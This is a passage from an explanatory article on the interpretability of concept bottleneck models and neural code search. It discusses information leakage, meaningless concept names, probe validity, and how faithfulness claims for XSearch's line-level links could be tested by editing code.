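$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $I$ is how much knowing the concept value reduces it. Suppose the label is 1 if at least one of two concepts is present, and each concept is independently present half the time. Knowing the true value of one concept removes 38% of the uncertainty. If its soft value reveals the label completely, knowing that value removes 100%, so the leakage score is the difference, 0.62. A second score measures how much the predicted concepts reveal about each other.

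Ordinary accuracy doesn't detect leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on images of simple 3D shapes. Both predicted concepts and labels with an accuracy of 1.000. The researchers then replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones. One model did as well as a classifier trained on true values, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. The second model had relied on information in its predicted values that the true values didn't contain.

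Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that this happens because training rewards each value for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. They add such a penalty. On MPI3D, an image dataset in which the chosen concepts reveal little about the label, a standard model's concept values removed 28% of the uncertainty about a relevant factor that wasn't among the concepts. The strictest penalty reduced this to zero, but accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, so nearly all of the standard model's success had depended on information outside the chosen concepts. On bird photos, the same penalty removed less of the extra information and lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

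*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a similar penalty reduced leakage while accuracy rose overall. But its leakage measurements use two older scores that Parisini and colleagues consider unreliable. One of these scores was well above zero even for models with hard values, which cannot leak in this way.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found a score of 0.0017 for one and 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model. The design with the lower score predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts, so its concept values carry almost no extra information.

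### Concepts that don't need to mean anything

A model can be accurate even when its concept names are nonsense. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built image classifiers that were more than 85% accurate, whether the concepts were random strings such as "yeoxs" or words from an article on Roman law.

A model can stay accurate with meaningless concepts if it computes both the concepts and the label with linear formulas, because the second formula can undo the first. Suppose an image has two features with values 3 and 5, and the model calculates "jurisprudentes" as their sum, 8, and "fifth" as their difference, 2. The final classifier can recover the original values as (8 − 2) / 2 and (8 + 2) / 2 and use those to predict the label, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the calculation of the concepts,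 and meaningless concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 points on one dataset.

XSearch is less vulnerable because it averages the matches with equal weights instead of passing them to a trained classifier. Extra information can therefore affect the score only by making a match stronger or weaker, but that can still mislead users. The encoder processes the whole query at once, so the embedding for "overwrite existing keys" may also contain information about merging dictionaries. Any snippet that merges dictionaries could then get a higher match for overwriting, and the displayed scores for merging and overwriting would partly measure the same thing.

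Hard match values (1 or 0) would limit this, but they suit classification better than ranking. A query with two concepts would have only three possible scores, so thousands of snippets could tie.

### Whether some leakage is acceptable

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that accurate models often need leakage because lists of concepts are rarely complete. If a list lacks "scales", for example, a model that uses only the listed concepts can't reliably recognise reptiles.

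He trained a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 additional unnamed values. It was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a model limited to the concepts. During training, he also rewarded correct labels after replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values, so people could still improve the classifier's predictions by correcting concepts. For each species, about four of the five most heavily weighted inputs matched those in the model without leakage.

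This is a good argument for the model's usefulness, but it doesn't make the explanation complete. The 26-point gain must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts, so a list of the five largest weights would omit information that decided many of the predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that a model without leakage can't explain more and is much less accurate. A search model could also accept a partial explanation in exchange for accuracy, provided it showed users how much of each score came from outside the named concepts.

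Corrections are also less reliable than his results suggest. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that correcting a concept can make predictions worse even when his conditions for harmless leakage hold almost exactly. Correcting only some of the concepts is a particular problem because it can remove one error while leaving another that had been cancelling it out. Suppose a classifier adds two concepts whose true values are 0 and 1, and the model predicts 0.9 and 0.1. These add up to the correct total, 1. If a user corrects only the first value, from 0.9 to 0, the total falls to 0.1.

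In a test on bird photos, the researchers corrected 50 concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, predictions in 91.2% of the orders were at some point worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for harmful corrections reduced this share to 51.4% and cut the average worst increase in error by more than 90%, while hardly changing accuracy.

### Selections that reveal the answer

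In a model such as Select-and-Rank, the selector processes the whole document, so its choice of sentences can pass on information that the ranker never receives directly.

Suppose the selector and ranker train together, and the selector learns to pick the opening sentence of relevant documents and the closing sentence of irrelevant ones. The ranker can then do well by giving high scores to anything that looks like an opening sentence. The selector has in effect already judged the document using all of its text, so a user who sees only the opening sentence won't find the reason for the score in its words.

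In document ranking, the ranker may depend on the pattern of the selector's choices as well as on the evidence in the chosen sentences. So far this is more a possible risk than an established problem, but the published tests of Select-and-Rank don't rule it out. A developer could check by giving the ranker equally relevant sentences chosen by people or by a different selector. If the scores dropped sharply, the ranker probably depended on the pattern. Training the ranker on sentences from several selectors should make such a pattern less useful.

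XSearch is less exposed to this problem because its score depends on the strength of the best match, not on which line provides it. However, mixing information across lines can have a similar effect. A line such as `return base` does very little, but its embedding may contain information about the whole function and so be the best match for "overwrite existing keys". Users would probably notice, though, that such a link makes no sense.

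### Names that don't fit what the model learned

A model can detect something that tends to occur with a concept instead of the concept itself. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) demonstrated this with concept probes, simple classifiers used to look for a concept in a network's internal activations.

The researchers first trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse" on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then trained a second probe, using as positive examples 50 images without horses that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing one. The second probe's training data therefore included no labelled horses. Across 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were 81% accurate and the second kind 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

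High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects the concept it is named after. But the experiment doesn't show that ordinary probes ignore horses. The ordinary probe selected the second probe's training images, so some of what it had learned about horses may have carried over.

Colamonaco and colleagues make the meaning of a concept easier to check by tying it to prototypes, which are image parts taken from the training data. Their model compares each part of a new image with the prototypes and gives the part the concepts of the prototypes it resembles. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", "red" means "looks like one of these two". A user who finds a wrong or irrelevant prototype can relabel or remove it. The researchers report accuracy similar to that of other concept models. However, a neural network still computes the similarity, so users can see which prototype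 matched but not why.

Both studies concern images, and their results may not carry over to code. In XSearch, the name of a concept comes from the user's own query, so the name is right, but the embedding behind it may have a different meaning. To check, developers could borrow the idea of prototypes and list the lines in the training data closest to "overwrite existing keys". If the list included lines that delete existing keys or leave them alone, the embedding would stand for something broader than overwriting.

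### What XSearch's "faithfulness" figures measure

Liu and colleagues report their results as measures of faithfulness. Across six programming languages, the recall of XSearch's links was above 80%, and for more than 88% of concepts a correct line was among the three most similar. A line counts as correct if it matches GPT-4o's labels. The figures therefore measure plausibility, since a model could pick the labelled line for reasons unrelated to its content. *FGR-ColBERT* (2026), which trains a ColBERT model to mark relevant words in documents, also measures agreement with labels from people and a language model, but calls it plausibility.

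Even as measures of plausibility, the figures are lenient. XSearch's score uses only the best line for each concept, but the top-three figure also counts a concept as correct when that line is wrong and the second or third is right. In a function with six candidate lines, one of them correct, three random picks would include the correct line half the time. The recall figure counts every labelled line whose similarity is above a threshold, whether or not it was the best match. A more informative figure would be how often the line used in the score is the labelled one.

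### Tests that would measure faithfulness

To test faithfulness, researchers would have to edit the code and see whether the score changes as the links imply. In snippet B, the line `for key, value in extra.items():` matches "merge two dictionaries" at 0.9 and "overwrite existing keys" at only 0.2. The line `base[key] = value` provides the 0.8 for overwriting. If these links are the whole story, the results of several edits are predictable:

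| Edit to snippet B | Expected result | Result that would count against the links |
|---|---|---|
| Replace `base[key] = value` with `pass` | Overwriting match falls to about 0.2, score to about 0.55 | The match stays high on another line |
| Change only the function's name | Both matches stay the same | The overwriting match falls |
| Delete a line without a link | The score stays the same | The score changes about as much as after deleting a linked line |
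| Add `if key not in base:` above the linked line | The overwriting match stays at 0.8 | The match falls |

The Python command `pass` does nothing, but it gives the loop a body. A loop without one could cause model errors for other reasons. If XSearch linked "overwrite existing keys" to `pass` with a strength of 0.7, that would be strong evidence that the match came from the surrounding code.

The same edit also shows that a link can be faithful to the model but wrong about the code. With `pass` in place, the function no longer merges anything, but the model might still match the loop to merging with a score of 0.9.

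If the match falls when the name changes in the second test, the model relies on a shortcut. A fall when the condition is added in the fourth test means that the model has correctly used the context, and the ranking improves. In both cases, the highlighted line was not the only cause of the original match.

Researchers could automate all these edits and run them on thousands of functions, including some from outside the training data. The average squared difference between the expected and actual changes would be a form of the infidelity measure. Liu and colleagues masked a query word to see what one competing model relied on, but they report no such test of XSearch's own links.

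### Checking a concept across different wordings

Even a faithful link explains only one match and doesn't show whether the model handles the concept reliably. *Diagnosable ColBERT* (Remy, 2026) addresses this problem in medical search. In its example, a search for "bartonellosis" misses a relevant case report because the report contains only "CSD", short for cat scratch disease. ColBERT's scores show that the two terms matched weakly, but not which one the model represents incorrectly.

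Remy proposes mapping ColBERT's token embeddings into a reference space, where clinical knowledge and experts' similarity judgements determine which concepts are close together. A tester can then check the position of each term separately. If "bartonellosis" is near the right disease but "CSD" isn't, the model represents the abbreviation incorrectly, and the remedy is to add training examples that link it to its full name. If both are in the wrong place, the model represents the disease itself incorrectly.

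The method can also find errors before anyone runs a search. In the exchange "Are you allergic to any of the following drugs?" and "Yes, to ranitidine", the embedding of "ranitidine" should reflect the allergy as well as the drug. If it lies close to the drug but far from anything about allergies, the model has failed to encode the context. Mixing context into the word's embedding is desirable here, which is another reason not to remove mixing entirely.

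*Diagnosable ColBERT* is a short position paper without measurements. Remy reports that the tool helped his team find problems with abbreviations, brand names and context, but he doesn't consider it a complete evaluation method. The check also depends on the quality of the reference space. In his proposed design, search uses a compressed version of the embeddings that testers inspect, so a term could be in the right place and still match badly if the compression removes an important distinction.

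A simpler version for XSearch would need no reference space. Developers could reword "overwrite existing keys" as "replace the values of duplicate keys" or "let new values win", and check whether each version links to the same line with similar strength. They could also keep the query and replace the loop with `base.update(extra)`, which does the same thing. Consistent links would show that the model can match the requirement in different forms. Developers would still need the editing tests, because a model that relied on the function's name could be just as consistent.
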